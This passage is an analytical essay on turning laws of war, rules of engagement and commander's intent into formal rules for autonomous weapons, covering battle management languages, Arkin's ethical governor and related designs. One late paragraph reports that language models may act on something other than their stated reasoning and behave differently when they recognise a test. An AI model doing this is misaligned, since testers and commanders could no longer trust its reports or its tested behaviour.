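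Priority labels are a simpler way to rank rules. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten rules of engagement for a checkpoint, six labeled "Critical" and four "High". The rules still depend on words such as "suspected" and "ambiguous". One Critical rule bars lethal force unless sensors confirm hostile intent, and a High rule limits the machine to watching and reporting if noncombatants are suspected to be present. If software treated the Critical rule's "unless" as permission and used the labels to settle conflicts, it could fire at a gunman in a crowd because Critical outranks High.

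The main drawback of defeasible logic is that someone has to rank the rules. Five rules that permit fire and five that forbid it form 25 opposing pairs, and someone may have to consider each pair. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) proposes making this easier by attaching modifiers to the rules to specify which rule overrides which. Adding a rule can also overturn conclusions that used to hold, so engineers have to repeat old tests after every addition.

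Computing time is less of a worry for simple rules. Maher proved that it grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set if the rules contain no variables. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) reports the same result for a related logic, but finds that the time can grow exponentially for arbitrary rules. A rule with variables, such as one about any vehicle near any building, stands for a separate rule for every pair, so 50 vehicles and 50 buildings produce 2,500 rules.

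Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, used such a logic to govern a simulated robot arm. The arm pushed a cube across a three-by-three grid whose centre cell was forbidden unless a sign turned green. Each legal decision took 16.6 milliseconds, compared with 12.5 seconds to plan each movement. But the robot obeyed the law in only 64.7 per cent of 400 runs, because it misjudged where its pushes would leave the cube. It obeyed in 93 per cent when given true positions instead of its own estimates. Another rule required the robot to move the cube out of the centre if it had entered, much as rule 1e told soldiers to avoid destroying a bridge if they had to fire on it. That duty came into force 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. Keeping a safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7 per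 cent.

Even the ban on the centre cell could be interpreted faithfully in several ways. It could apply to the cube's middle or its whole area, and to its entire path or only where it stopped. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs both ways, and compliance with the rule ranged from 65.5 to 97.8 per cent. "Do not fire into" a building raises the same question. Officers in the Third Infantry Division tried to keep artillery strikes 500 metres from listed sites, and sometimes reduced this to 300. The standard volley of rockets scattered grenades over a radius of about a kilometre. If the officers measured from the aim point, a strike could meet the 500-metre distance and still drop grenades on a school.

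### Schieman's three difficulties

A ranking helps only if somebody knows which rule should take priority. Schieman gives three reasons why following the laws of war is harder than it looks, one of which is that rules vary in kind. An instruction such as "if the value is 1, write 0" needs no interpretation, while "treat people with respect" implies many smaller duties. Most laws fall between the two. Rules also differ in whether they require an action or only permit it. In chess, for example, white must move first, but no player has to castle. The card mixes all these kinds of rule. It permits attacks on hostile forces, requires positive identification, and ends by reminding soldiers to conduct themselves with dignity and honour, which a programmer has no obvious way to write as a condition.

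Schieman's second difficulty is that the meanings of words vary. People ordinarily draw on social norms to judge what is "reasonable", and these norms differ between communities, so the same rule may be stricter in one place than another. The meanings of "necessary" and "proportionate" probably vary in the same way. A threshold that engineers set with one country's lawyers might therefore be wrong for an ally using the same weapon.

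The third difficulty is reconciling rules with one another and with past interpretation. The Hague Regulations of 1907 prohibit killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". In a 1956 manual, the US Army interpreted this as a ban on assassination, which a programmer with only the original sentence would be unlikely to guess.

Schieman's best example of this concerns medical vehicles. The first Geneva Convention of 1949 makes the red cross and red crescent signs that protect medical staff and vehicles. During counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often allowed troops to fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that appeared to be giving life-saving care. This was legal because the vehicles did not carry the sign, but the sign exists so that wounded people can get the care these vehicles seemed to be providing. The troops also had a reason to fire, because the enemy often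 used unmarked vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence after a fight.

In defeasible form, the orders might be:

```
r1: unmarked_vehicle, at_fight_scene  => may_fire
r2: red_cross_or_crescent             => not may_fire    (r2 beats r1)
```

When the crew of an unmarked van is bandaging a casualty, r1 applies and r2 does not, so the software finds no conflict and permits fire. A soldier with the same orders might also fire, but could instead hesitate and ask, because soldiers learn the purpose of the red cross.

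A programmer could add a rule that any vehicle giving care is off limits. That would protect the van if sensors could recognise first aid, but it would also let the enemy collect rifles in a van with a man on a stretcher. Schieman observes that different levels of legal authority may weigh such considerations differently. He has some sympathy for the reply that a weapon need only comply with the law, whether or not it represents the rules, but a compliant weapon would still face the same choice about the van. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes running rules of engagement and the commander's intent as machine clauses reviewed by a legal officer, and leaves lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper. A legal officer reviewing r1 and r2 would find both lawful but would still have to ask the commander whether to spare the van.

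## Battle management languages: orders written in a formal grammar

The 2003 card covered when soldiers could shoot. Their tasks came in separate orders, written mostly in prose, which is just as hard for software to use. By the 1990s, the US Army's standard message formats had many fields that a computer could read, but the execution paragraph of an order, which holds the intent and the tasks, was still free text. As a result, when officers sent orders to simulated units in large training exercises, support staff had to help the simulation act on them.

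In 2001 a group working on Army simulations proposed a battle management language (BML), an unambiguous language for orders and reports that real troops, simulated troops and future robots could all use.

### One order in five fields

Battle management languages began with the five Ws, a scheme that armed forces already shared. An order that follows it is "2 Platoon is to defend the bridge from 0400 on Tuesday so that the brigade can cross on Thursday."

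| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | 2 Platoon |
| What | defend |
| Where | the bridge |
| When | from 0400 on Tuesday |
| Why | so that the brigade can cross on Thursday |

Tolk, Blais and colleagues (2009), in *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages*, showed that these fields are still ambiguous. "Where" could be the place the platoon occupies or the place where the action happens, and the two differ if the platoon defends the bridge from a hill 300 metres away. The detail needed in "what" depends on the recipient. "Defend" is enough for a unit that can plan for itself, but a robot that cannot may need the task broken into steps it can execute.

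### The production rule for an order

Ulrich Schade, a German computational linguist, and Michael Hieb, of George Mason University in Virginia, developed the five Ws into the Command and Control Lexical Grammar. A grammar of this kind consists of production rules, each of which specifies how to build a larger expression from smaller ones. Their general rule for a single task is:

```
OB -> Verb Tasker Taskee (Affected | Action) Where
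      Start-When (End-When) Why Label (Mod)*
```

`OB` is a basic order expression. Brackets mark elements that some orders omit, the vertical bar separates alternatives, and the asterisk allows any number of modifiers.

| Element | Meaning | In the bridge order |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | the task, from a fixed vocabulary | defend |
| Tasker | who gives the order | B Company |
| Taskee | who carries it out | 2 Platoon |
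| Affected or Action | the object, unit or other activity that the task concerns | Bridge 7 |
| Where | a place or a route | at Bridge 7 |
| Start-When | when to begin | 0400 Tuesday |
| End-When | when to stop | (omitted) |
| Why | the reason | to enable task 15 |
| Label | an identifier for this task | task 12 |
| Mod | further details, such as speed or formation | (none) |

Each verb has its own version of the rule. "Defend" takes a place and "advance" takes a route, so a program can reject an order to advance that has no route. The vocabulary came from a data model that NATO countries used to exchange information between their command systems. The data model contains units, places and actions, but only the grammar determines which combinations of them make a complete order.

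At Balaclava, a label could have linked Raglan's third and fourth orders, and his staff would have had to identify particular guns in the `Affected` element.

In the bridge order, task 15 is the brigade's crossing. If headquarters cancels the crossing, software can find every task whose reason refers to task 15 and warn the units concerned that their purpose has gone. That covers part of what Shattuck's company commanders had to work out for themselves, though the software could not determine what the platoon should do instead. The reference also works only if the recipient has the order that contains task 15. A headquarters that reused the number 15 would risk the same kind of confusion as the reuse of track number 4474 on the *Vincennes*.

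### Expanded purpose, key tasks and end state

A full order needs more than a list of tasks, so the grammar has a rule for the whole:

```
S -> CI OB* C_Sp* C_T*
```

`CI` is the command intent. The individual tasks come next, then the spatial coordination (boundaries and lines on the map), then the temporal coordination, which relates the tasks to each other in time.

Hieb and Schade (2007) observed that there were well-established ways to model the state of the battlefield but not a commander's intent. They wanted a form for intent that a computer could process automatically and that still conveyed the commander's goals and concept of operations. They divided intent into an expanded purpose, key tasks and an end state, following US Army doctrine of the time.

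A machine can do most with the end state, which describes a situation much as a report does, except that the situation does not exist yet. For the bridge it might be:

```
bridge_7.standing AND bridge_7.holder == friendly
AND brigade.position == east_bank
```

A planning program can search for actions that lead to this condition, and a simulator can check whether a plan reaches it. Key tasks belong to the force as a whole, so they have no taskee. A program could treat them as a checklist and look for a unit able to do whatever remains undone. The expanded purpose, which is the broader reason for the operation, gives a program much less to work with. If the purpose is another task, the program can follow the label to that task. But no sensor measures whether the townspeople's confidence has been restored, so for a purpose like that somebody has to choose a proxy.

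Later researchers tried variations on this approach. *The Operations Intent and Effects Model* (2013) set out how intent, actions and effects relate, so that people and decision-support software could share one statement of intent. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022) reduced intent to goals and constraints, and described a model trained to infer them from ordinary language so that nobody had to enter them by hand.

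### Things a commander wants to prevent

The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how people communicate intent, found that they sometimes state "antigoals", outcomes they do not want. A later survey of British, Swedish, Canadian, American and NATO doctrine found no mention of them. Tolk and colleagues thought a command language had to mark the difference between achieving something and avoiding it, which seems trivial to people but matters a great deal to software. Between times *a* and *b*, the two kinds of aim are:

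```
achieve(G):  G is true at some time from a to b
avoid(B):    B is false at every time from a to b
```

The order "Get the brigade across" is complete once the brigade has crossed, but "Let no enemy cross before Thursday" can fail at any moment before then, and nobody can confirm that it has succeeded until Thursday. If a robot treated the second order like the first and marked it complete as soon as its condition held, it would check the bridge on Tuesday, find that no enemy had crossed, and leave two days early.

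Prohibitions need similar care when one machine sends orders to another. Each prohibition has to be a separate task, because the recipient will not infer it from context. Tolk and colleagues give the example "do not cross phase line alpha", where the phase line is a line on the map.

Their paper also shows how easily a formal definition can go wrong. They recommend the computer scientist James Allen's standard set of relations between time intervals, but define "X during Y" to mean that Y starts before X starts and Y ends before X ends. The second half is backwards, because X has to end first. If an order allowed artillery to fire smoke only during the brigade's crossing, software built to the printed definition would require the smoke to outlast the crossing, and would even accept smoke that began after the crossing was over. The data model that implements Allen's relations presumably has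 them right. But code written from the paper could pass every test against its specification and still fail validation, because the specification itself is wrong.

### The same order in two machines

An order written in a formal grammar can assign a machine to defend a bridge, but it doesn't include the rules that determine what the machine does when a truck approaches. Tolk and colleagues noted that command systems held rules of engagement and doctrine as free text, while simulators implemented them as state machines, which are programs with a fixed set of situations and a fixed response to each event in each situation. Different companies and countries had written these programs, so two simulators could accept the same order and carry it out differently. They concluded that a message format cannot control how the receiving system executes a plan.

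They proposed a decision matrix to bridge the gap, specifying the next task for each combination of current task and event. For example, if an artillery unit receives a second call for fire while answering the first, its next task is to check which has priority before going on. An order could refer to a particular matrix, and engineers could use that matrix to generate a simulator's state machine or check an existing one.

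This is a sensible idea because it puts the responses to events where a commander could inspect them. But filling in the matrix takes considerable work. Twenty tasks and 30 events make 600 cells, and somebody who knows the commander's intent ought to look at each. The matrix also doesn't settle whose rules of engagement apply. Tolk and colleagues wrote that designers must decide whether the sender of an order specifies them or the recipient uses its own. For an armed robot lent to an ally, that choice could determine whom it shoots. The Naval Postgraduate School, where one of the paper's authors worked, has since developed a mission language whose plans can be proved.

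Reports pose a different difficulty because they can be uncertain. Tolk and colleagues give the example of a report of ten to twelve "likely hostile" soldiers near a bridgehead. A formal language can have fields for the range of numbers and the degree of confidence, so that the recipient also receives the uncertainty. Whoever writes a rule that uses the report must still set the confidence level at which "likely hostile" counts as hostile.

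### From C-BML to C2SIM

The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO) took up the idea in 2004. A study group with over 100 members from 11 countries recommended a standard for coalitions, and in 2006 SISO set up a group to write it. The standard, called Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML), was planned in three phases: a data model able to represent orders, a formal grammar, and an ontology, which formally defines the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them.

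In 2008, SISO published a standard for describing the starting position of a military scenario. It published C-BML as a standard in 2014, and in 2020 it replaced both with C2SIM (Command and Control Systems – Simulation Systems Interoperation).

C2SIM is built around the ontology. The *C2SIM Specification*, a guide from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes the ontology as having a core, a general military extension and a further extension for land operations. Software converts the ontology into a schema, a template that computers use to check messages. This catches a missing field or a misspelt task, but not a correctly formatted order to defend the wrong bridge.

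The standard has changed slowly since then. TNO's guide lists the two 2020 documents, one for C2SIM itself and one for the land extension. OpenC2SIM's *Welcome to the C2SIM Project Home*, the download page for the free software, offers version 1.0.1 as its latest general schema, plus a trial schema from 2023 and tools from 2024 for CWIX, NATO's annual interoperability exercise. Halldale's *NATO Pushes Forward on Simulation Standards* (2025) reported that work on the standards continued into 2025, when experts from NATO's modelling and simulation group attended SISO's annual workshop. NATO adopts SISO's products through its standardisation agreements.

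Robots were among the intended users from the beginning, but work to include them in the standard came late. *C2SIM Operationalization Extended to Autonomous Systems* describes an extension for them that NATO's modelling and simulation centre developed in a robotics project. The extension is not among the standards in TNO's guide.

### NATO's trials

NATO set up a technical group, MSG-048, in 2006 to find out whether the language could connect one country's command systems to another's simulations. At the group's first demonstration, held at a simulation conference in the United States in 2007, Dutch, Norwegian and American command systems sent orders through a shared web service to three national simulations. The German institute where Schade worked supplied an editor for writing orders in the grammar, and the team added it to two of the three command systems. Eight pieces of software from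 six nations worked together.

That was an achievement for the time, because armies had usually connected such systems one pair at a time, if at all. The result concerns whether the systems could exchange orders and act on them, not whether the simulated units did what the officers intended.

A second group, MSG-085, studied how to use the language alongside armies' existing message systems. This required a format for a complete NATO operations order, which Pullen, Ababneh and colleagues at George Mason University built from their earlier format for a US Army order. A third group, MSG-145, tested C2SIM itself, including at CWIX in June 2019, before SISO's members voted on it. OpenC2SIM publishes the orders from those tests and the server's log for 20 June. An outsider could use these records to check which messages passed between the systems. To find out whether an order served its purpose,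 they would also have to ask the officers who wrote it, as Shattuck did.

### Casualties nobody mentions

Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025), in *How a machine can understand the command intent*, expected future planning software to try out many courses of action in a simulated war game and score each one based on the commander's intent. At the time, somebody had to program that intent by hand. Their tool instead read the commander's free-text intent statement, picked out the relevant information, and showed the commander its interpretation as a back brief. It then computed a measure of effectiveness from the intent.

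They proposed a numerical measure of how well the tool understood a statement, and also tried the tool with platoon commanders of the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade. The officers were pleasantly surprised by how much it understood and liked being able to check its interpretation. Their approval is encouraging but weak evidence of accuracy. A back brief shows the commander what the tool has misread, but is less likely to reveal what he left out, because he may fill in the missing part from memory without noticing.

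Schadd and colleagues recognised the problem. They explain that people with a common education, history and mindset can leave more of their intent unsaid, such as that a mission should avoid casualties (quoted in Freestone, 2026, *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*). Where education and culture differ, the unstated intents may differ too, and the mission may turn out badly.

A small invented example shows how much this can matter to a program that ranks plans. Plan A holds the bridge with probability 0.90 and costs 30 casualties on average, and plan B holds it with probability 0.85 and costs three. If the intent mentions only the bridge, the program picks A. Now let *V* be the number of casualties the commander would accept to be certain of holding the bridge:

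```
score(A) = 0.90 V - 30
score(B) = 0.85 V - 3
A beats B only if 0.05 V > 27, so V > 540
```

Hardly any commander would accept 540 casualties for one bridge, and his officers would know that without being told. The program picked A because its score left out casualties, which is the same as giving them a weight of zero.

Adding casualties to the list of constraints would cover only one of many such assumptions. Others include not flattening the town and keeping enough fuel to get home, and commanders state few of them. Freestone argues, correctly, that neither a machine nor a person could extract them from the order alone, and that both must have them already or find them in the context. This is less discouraging than it was, because a present-day language model has been trained on enough text to infer that armies try to avoid casualties. It is much less likely to infer this commander's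 value of *V*, which may change from one day to the next.

### Can one language serve both?

Writing for the Australian Army's research centre, Freestone opposes commanding machines in natural language and claims that no language, including any battle management language, can yet serve for communication both between people and with machines. Freestone argues that anything based on natural language inherits too much ambiguity for a machine to act on.

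Freestone's argument doesn't fully apply to the formal grammars. Schade and Hieb's grammar uses English words but has fixed rules for combining them, and Schade insisted that a BML could not be a natural language. The grammar's weakness is that officers don't use it to talk to each other. The passage containing Freestone's argument relies on a 2011 paper about the grammar and does not discuss C2SIM.

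The standards community replies, in effect, that nobody has to talk in the formal language. In TNO's guide, each country keeps its own command system, and C2SIM carries the messages between them. An officer fills in a form or draws on a map, software produces the formal order, and another country's system displays it in a format its officers are used to. The 2007 demonstration did this with simulated units at the receiving end. Even so, the guide quotes a NATO report that says "we are working toward" the day when coalitions can connect their systems simply by switching them on.

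Freestone is therefore right that no single language does both jobs in general use, but people and machines can still share an order if it fits the fields. Problems arise when part of the order does not fit. If the company commander types "don't lose the platoon over this" as a remark at the bottom of the order, the soldiers at the bridge will take it into account, but a robot that reads only the formal fields will defend the bridge as if the remark were not there.

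## The ethical governor: laws of war as constraints on a robot's actions

Formal orders leave out the rules on when a robot may shoot. The best-known proposal for building those rules into a weapon is the ethical governor, which Klincewicz criticised. The roboticist Ronald Arkin developed it at the Georgia Institute of Technology and described it in a 2007 technical report and a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The US Army Research Office paid for the work with a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM. In the 2007 report, Arkin called his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision", a passage that Schneier (2008) quotes in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

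The name comes from the device that kept the speed of James Watt's steam engine within limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It receives an action that the rest of the robot has proposed and, if the action is lethal, either blocks it or lets it through, but it never picks a target itself.

### From proposed shot to permission

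The governor evaluates a shot only if somebody has authorised lethal force, there is a military need for it, and somebody has accepted responsibility. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a separate program that advises the operator on that responsibility before the mission. The target must also be "discriminated", which means that the robot's perception software has put it in a class such as "combatant" with at least the level of certainty that people set for each mission.

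The governor then checks its stored constraints, which are either prohibitions or obligations. Write f for each prohibition and o for each obligation:

```
permit = discriminated
         and not (f1 or f2 or ... or fm)
         and (o1 or o2 or ... or on)
```

One matching prohibition is enough to block the shot. If none matches, the governor still blocks it unless at least one obligation requires force. When the governor blocks a shot, it reports the reason to the robot's planning software and the operator. If it allows the shot, a further step estimates the collateral damage and may still stop the attack.

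If a programmer forgets to list an obligation, the robot holds fire when it should have attacked, but if he forgets a prohibition, it may attack something the law protects.

The obligations also distort the rules they come from. The laws of war forbid many things but don't require anyone to shoot, so obligations have to come from rules of engagement, which mostly give permission. The 2003 card in Iraq, for example, allowed troops to attack hostile forces. The governor has no category for "may", so a programmer would have to enter that permission as "must". This alone would not make the robot fire, since the governor only checks shots that other software proposes. But a soldier can let a lawful target go, and for a robot to do the same, some other part of it would have to decide when to hold fire. No part did this in Arkin's demonstrations, because the team had the controller propose an attack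 on every enemy it identified, to give the governor something to block.

### One stored constraint

The prototype's rule on cultural sites looked like this, slightly shortened:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | prohibition |
| Origin | laws of war |
| Active | yes |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | bars attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
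| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The descriptions are for people to read, and the program tests only the logical form. The design keeps constraints from the laws of war in a long-term store, which people can change only with two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into a short-term store.

The logical form is a proxy for the law in the description, which protects the building itself. The logical form prohibits firing on any target within a certain distance of the building, and somebody has to choose that distance. It also lacks the 2003 card's exception for self-defence, so if an enemy fired from beside a museum, the governor would block return fire. A programmer could add `AND NOT TargetFiringOnOwnTroops`. Exceptions have to go inside the constraint because any prohibition overrides every obligation, and a rule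 with two or three exceptions brings back all the problems with nested conditionals.

### The Taliban funeral

In July 2006 an American drone photographed a group of Taliban standing in rows in a cemetery in southern Afghanistan. NBC News counted 190 and reported that officers wanted to fire the drone's missiles but that their rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries. CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban* reports that the military confirmed it had considered an attack and decided against it, but gave no reason.

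One of the governor's test scenarios is almost the same case. A simulated drone on a set route detects enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it is authorized to attack. The controller proposes an attack, but the governor blocks it because the cultural-site prohibition applies.

| Fact | Source in the simulation | What a real drone would need |
|---|---|---|
| The group is inside the attack zone | positions compared with the mission map | the same |
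| The place is a protected cemetery | people had marked it beforehand | an accurate map, and a decision that graves count as cultural property |
| The group consists of enemy soldiers | the scenario supplied it | a way to tell fighters from mourners |
| The identification is certain enough | the scenario supplied it | a tested estimate of how often the software is right |
| A funeral is taking place | not among the facts the team listed | a long period of observation |

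The officers in Afghanistan watched for "a significant period of time" and concluded that the group was probably burying men killed earlier that day. The program would have blocked the shot using only the map. It would also have blocked it if the men had been cleaning rifles among the graves, but not if they had been burying their dead in an unmarked field. It could have let the drone attack once they had walked far enough from the cemetery, provided they were still in the zone. The American commanders may have reasoned similarly, since their statement only ruled out a strike "at that specific location and time".

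### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

In a second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applies, but an obligation to engage enemy convoys does, so the program estimates collateral damage. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries different release positions, discarding any that would break a prohibition and keeping the one that does the least harm. It then looks up whether that much harm is acceptable given the target's importance, which is rated from one to five. It tries a weaker weapon only if the harm is unacceptable.

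The convoy's rating of two permitted a low level of collateral damage. The program chose a 500-pound bomb and a release position that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

The drone was also carrying four Hellfire missiles. By the team's invented figures, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of stopping such a convoy and each missile had a 20 per cent chance. The bomb endangered civilians within 2,000 feet, and a missile endangered those within 20. If the missiles' chances are independent, firing all four would have a 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent, chance of stopping the convoy and would not endanger a taxi more than 20 feet from any impact. The program did not compare the two options because it stopped at the first acceptable one.

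Arkin wanted this step to follow the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, under which attackers must try to reduce harm to civilians and accept some sacrifice to do it. Lowering the chance of success by 31 percentage points to spare a taxi is the kind of sacrifice Walzer had in mind. A commander might refuse to make it if the convoy were important, but this one was not. Software that passes verification against that algorithm could still fail validation against Walzer's principle.

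The scenarios showed that stored rules could block a shot or move a bomb when given the right facts, but not that a robot could obtain those facts. The team called accurate target identification in the confusion of battle a major assumption of the research. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin called the work "baby-steps" and said it was not ready for the field.

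### From governing weapons to grading them

No army is publicly known to have put the governor on a weapon. Arkin told Robohub that his laboratory had adapted it for health care, where it monitors interactions between patients and their caregivers. Military interest has since shifted towards testing. In December 2024 the US defence research agency, DARPA (2024), announced seven contracts to develop ways to measure whether autonomous weapons can follow human ethical norms.

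*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a DARPA-funded paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a score for each weapon. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal, one means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean that it exceeds that minimum. Letters mark extra abilities, such as applying double intention. Testers would run many simulated variants of a mission, and the paper's example is again the 2009 convoy, including the taxi. Varying the scene improves on testing two scripted cases. The paper lists commander's intent among the values to measure, but the scores it describes cover only law and ethics.

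### The targeting cycle as a program

A design from 2022, presented at a workshop on norms in multi-agent systems, starts from the commander's work instead of the robot's last action. Commanders in NATO and the US forces choose targets in a cycle of six phases: analysing the goal, analysing targets, comparing weapons, assigning them, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, attach legal tests to these phases. Write MA for the military advantage expected from an attack and IH for the incidental harm to civilians. Two of the tests are then:

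```
proportionality:  IH / MA must be no greater than p
minimisation:     choose the attack with the lowest IH / MA
```

Trained networks list the possible attacks, predict their results, and estimate MA and IH. The tests that follow are written as explicit rules so that a lawyer can inspect them. People would score sample outcomes for military advantage, civilian lives and so on, and the network that estimates values would learn to predict their scores.

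In the convoy case, the minimisation test might rank a Hellfire and the drone's chain gun equally, even though the gun had only a 2 per cent chance of success. If both weapons spared the taxi, both would have a ratio of zero.

There is a plainer mistake in the formula for choosing between targets. Under the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who can gain a similar advantage from several targets must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The formula reads, in effect:

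```
if MA(x) is close to MA(y) and IH(x) < IH(y)
then select x
else select y
```

Let x be a fuel depot with an advantage of 10 and y a truck with an advantage of 2. The advantages are not similar, so the legal rule doesn't apply, but the formula selects the truck. Swapping the letters makes it select the depot. Kwik and colleagues describe the rule correctly in their text, and they planned a formal and legal check of all the tests, which would probably have caught the error.

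The two designs put human judgment in different places:

| Question | Arkin's governor | Targeting-cycle design |
|---|---|---|
| What is the attack for? | attack zones and obligations for the mission | minimum scores for the values that make up military advantage |
| How much is the target worth? | a number from one to five | a network's estimate, learned from people's scores |
| How much civilian harm is acceptable? | a table for each level of importance | the ratio p |
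| Who can step in? | an operator, who can override constraints | nobody has to, though a person could do any step |

The governor relies on numbers that someone can set for the day's mission. In the newer design, a target's value depends partly on scores given to examples long before, by people who may know nothing about this commander's plans. But the newer design also represents the commander's goals separately. Kwik and colleagues present it as a framework without a working system, and neither approach has evidence from the field.

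### Who is a civilian, and what is the attack for?

Both designs depend on facts, and establishing those facts is harder than writing the rules. Kwik and colleagues concede that telling combatants from civilians may still be very difficult, though they expect software to manage easier tasks, such as telling military from civil aircraft. Arkin has also listed recognizing targets, and recognizing people who are wounded or have surrendered, among the unsolved problems.

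Image recognition has improved greatly since 2009, and a current model could probably recognise a funeral from the air. But "civilian" is a legal status that depends on what a person does, and a camera cannot show whether a man in ordinary clothes laid a mine the night before. Even if the robot had perfect information, the difficulties Schieman found in the rules themselves would remain.

A filter on actions also captures little of their purpose. Suppose the platoon's bridge must stay usable for Thursday's crossing, and an enemy convoy drives onto it. None of the governor's prohibitions covers the bridge, because it is not a hospital or a cultural site. The drone is obliged to engage convoys, so it may drop a bomb that destroys the bridge. A programmer could prohibit damage to that bridge or, in the newer design, make its survival a value with a minimum score. Either would work, provided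 someone thought to protect the bridge before the mission.

In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues found that existing approaches to robot ethics were either highly abstract or so closely tied to one robot's software that nobody could repeat them on another. Arkin told Robohub that his architecture was meant to be general.

### Human conduct as the standard

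In *Counterpoint* (2015), Arkin argues that a robot doesn't have to follow the laws of war perfectly, only better than soldiers do, and he considers their record a low bar. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. It feels no anger, can combine information faster, and doesn't have to fall into scenario fulfilment (fitting new information to what one already expects), as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. In *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* (2023), Howard calls Arkin's argument by far the most compelling case for moral gains from autonomous weapons.

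The point about self-protection is the strongest. The Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down the Tornado because they believed a missile was coming at them, and an army might accept the loss of an uncrewed battery to avoid that mistake. The point about scenario fulfilment is weaker. The computers on the *Vincennes* had the better data, but the Patriot's computer forced the Tornado into one of its own categories without any emotion being involved.

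The standard is also hard to apply because it needs a human error rate for comparable missions. Arkin relies on a US Army survey of soldiers in Iraq, which Schieman describes as showing permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture, but such attitudes do not establish how often soldiers wrongly shoot civilians. If soldiers on some mission wrongly shot civilians in one engagement in 100, a robot would need about 300 realistic trials without such an error to give 95 per cent confidence that its error rate was lower.

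*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports the results of an online survey from Arkin's Army project. It found that 66 per cent of respondents wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and about 59 per cent thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. The typical respondent was a well-educated man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the survey is a poor guide to public opinion.

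Arkin limits the claim to what he calls bounded morality, meaning moral standards within the situations a system was designed for, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter. He told the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot* that giving machines human moral reasoning was "not possible" any time soon. In 2015 he supported a moratorium until researchers knew whether the humanitarian benefits were real. He also recommended using such weapons only in wars between states and not in counter-insurgencies, which would exclude the war in which the Taliban held their funeral.

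### Following a rule and complying with it

If a weapon is judged by its behaviour, it may not matter whether it represents the law, since a machine that never attacks civilians protects them equally well whatever its internal workings. Schieman raises this compliance argument against his own position and answers it with the philosopher Paul Boghossian's theory of rule-following. On this theory, someone follows a rule only if they accept it and act in line with it, and their acceptance explains the action and makes it rational.

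Schieman distinguishes complying with a rule from following it. When he types with his shoes on, he complies with an imaginary rule that he must wear shoes while typing, but he isn't following it, because the rule has no influence on what he does. A network trained on lawful engagements could comply with the ban on attacking civilians in the same way, without having learned that the ban is absolute. Schieman also doubts that such a network could extend a rule to new kinds of cases, since it has no explicit version of the rule to reason from.

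The governor doesn't fit either side of this contrast well. It has an explicit rule that explains every shot it blocks, but it has no understanding of cemeteries and will fail if the map is out of date. A trained network might comply more often, but people can read the explicit rule and check that it controls the trigger.

Language models of 2025 and 2026 have weakened Schieman's doubt about new cases. They can state the ban on attacking civilians, apply it to a new situation and give reasons, at least when the situation is described in words. But a model can state a rule correctly and act on something else, and researchers have found that its written reasoning may omit what produced its answer. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. This difference is a serious problem for the compliance argument, because almost all the evidence of a new weapon's behaviour has to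 come from tests.

The compliance argument is right about what civilians need from a weapon, but a commander also needs some reason to expect good behaviour in untested conditions. A fixed rule between a trained system and the trigger can provide part of that reason, even if nothing in the machine understands the law. The rule could block a shot at the funeral, but only if the trained system recognised the funeral and didn't mistake the mourners for a column of troops.

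## Mission plans that can be proved: the Naval Postgraduate School's work

Arkin's governor checks each shot as the robot proposes it. Since the 1990s, a group at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, has worked on setting a robot's whole sequence of tasks before launch, including the points where it must stop and ask. Don Brutzman and his colleagues want a mission plan that an officer can read and approve and a robot can run without anyone rewriting it. If the plan is simple enough, someone can also check every course the mission could take.

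### Captain, watch officers and crew

*The Rational Behavior Software Architecture for Intelligent Ships* (Byrnes, Healey and colleagues, 1996) described the group's control software, the Rational Behavior Model, which has three levels that correspond to a submarine's crew. The strategic level chooses the next goal, as the captain does. The tactical level carries out that goal, for example by searching an area, which is the watch officers' job. The execution level moves the rudder and runs the motors, as junior sailors do when ordered.

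The strategic level starts a task and waits for a report on how it ended. That report can come from a robot, a simulator or a person at a keyboard, so an officer can rehearse a mission by playing the part of the robot.

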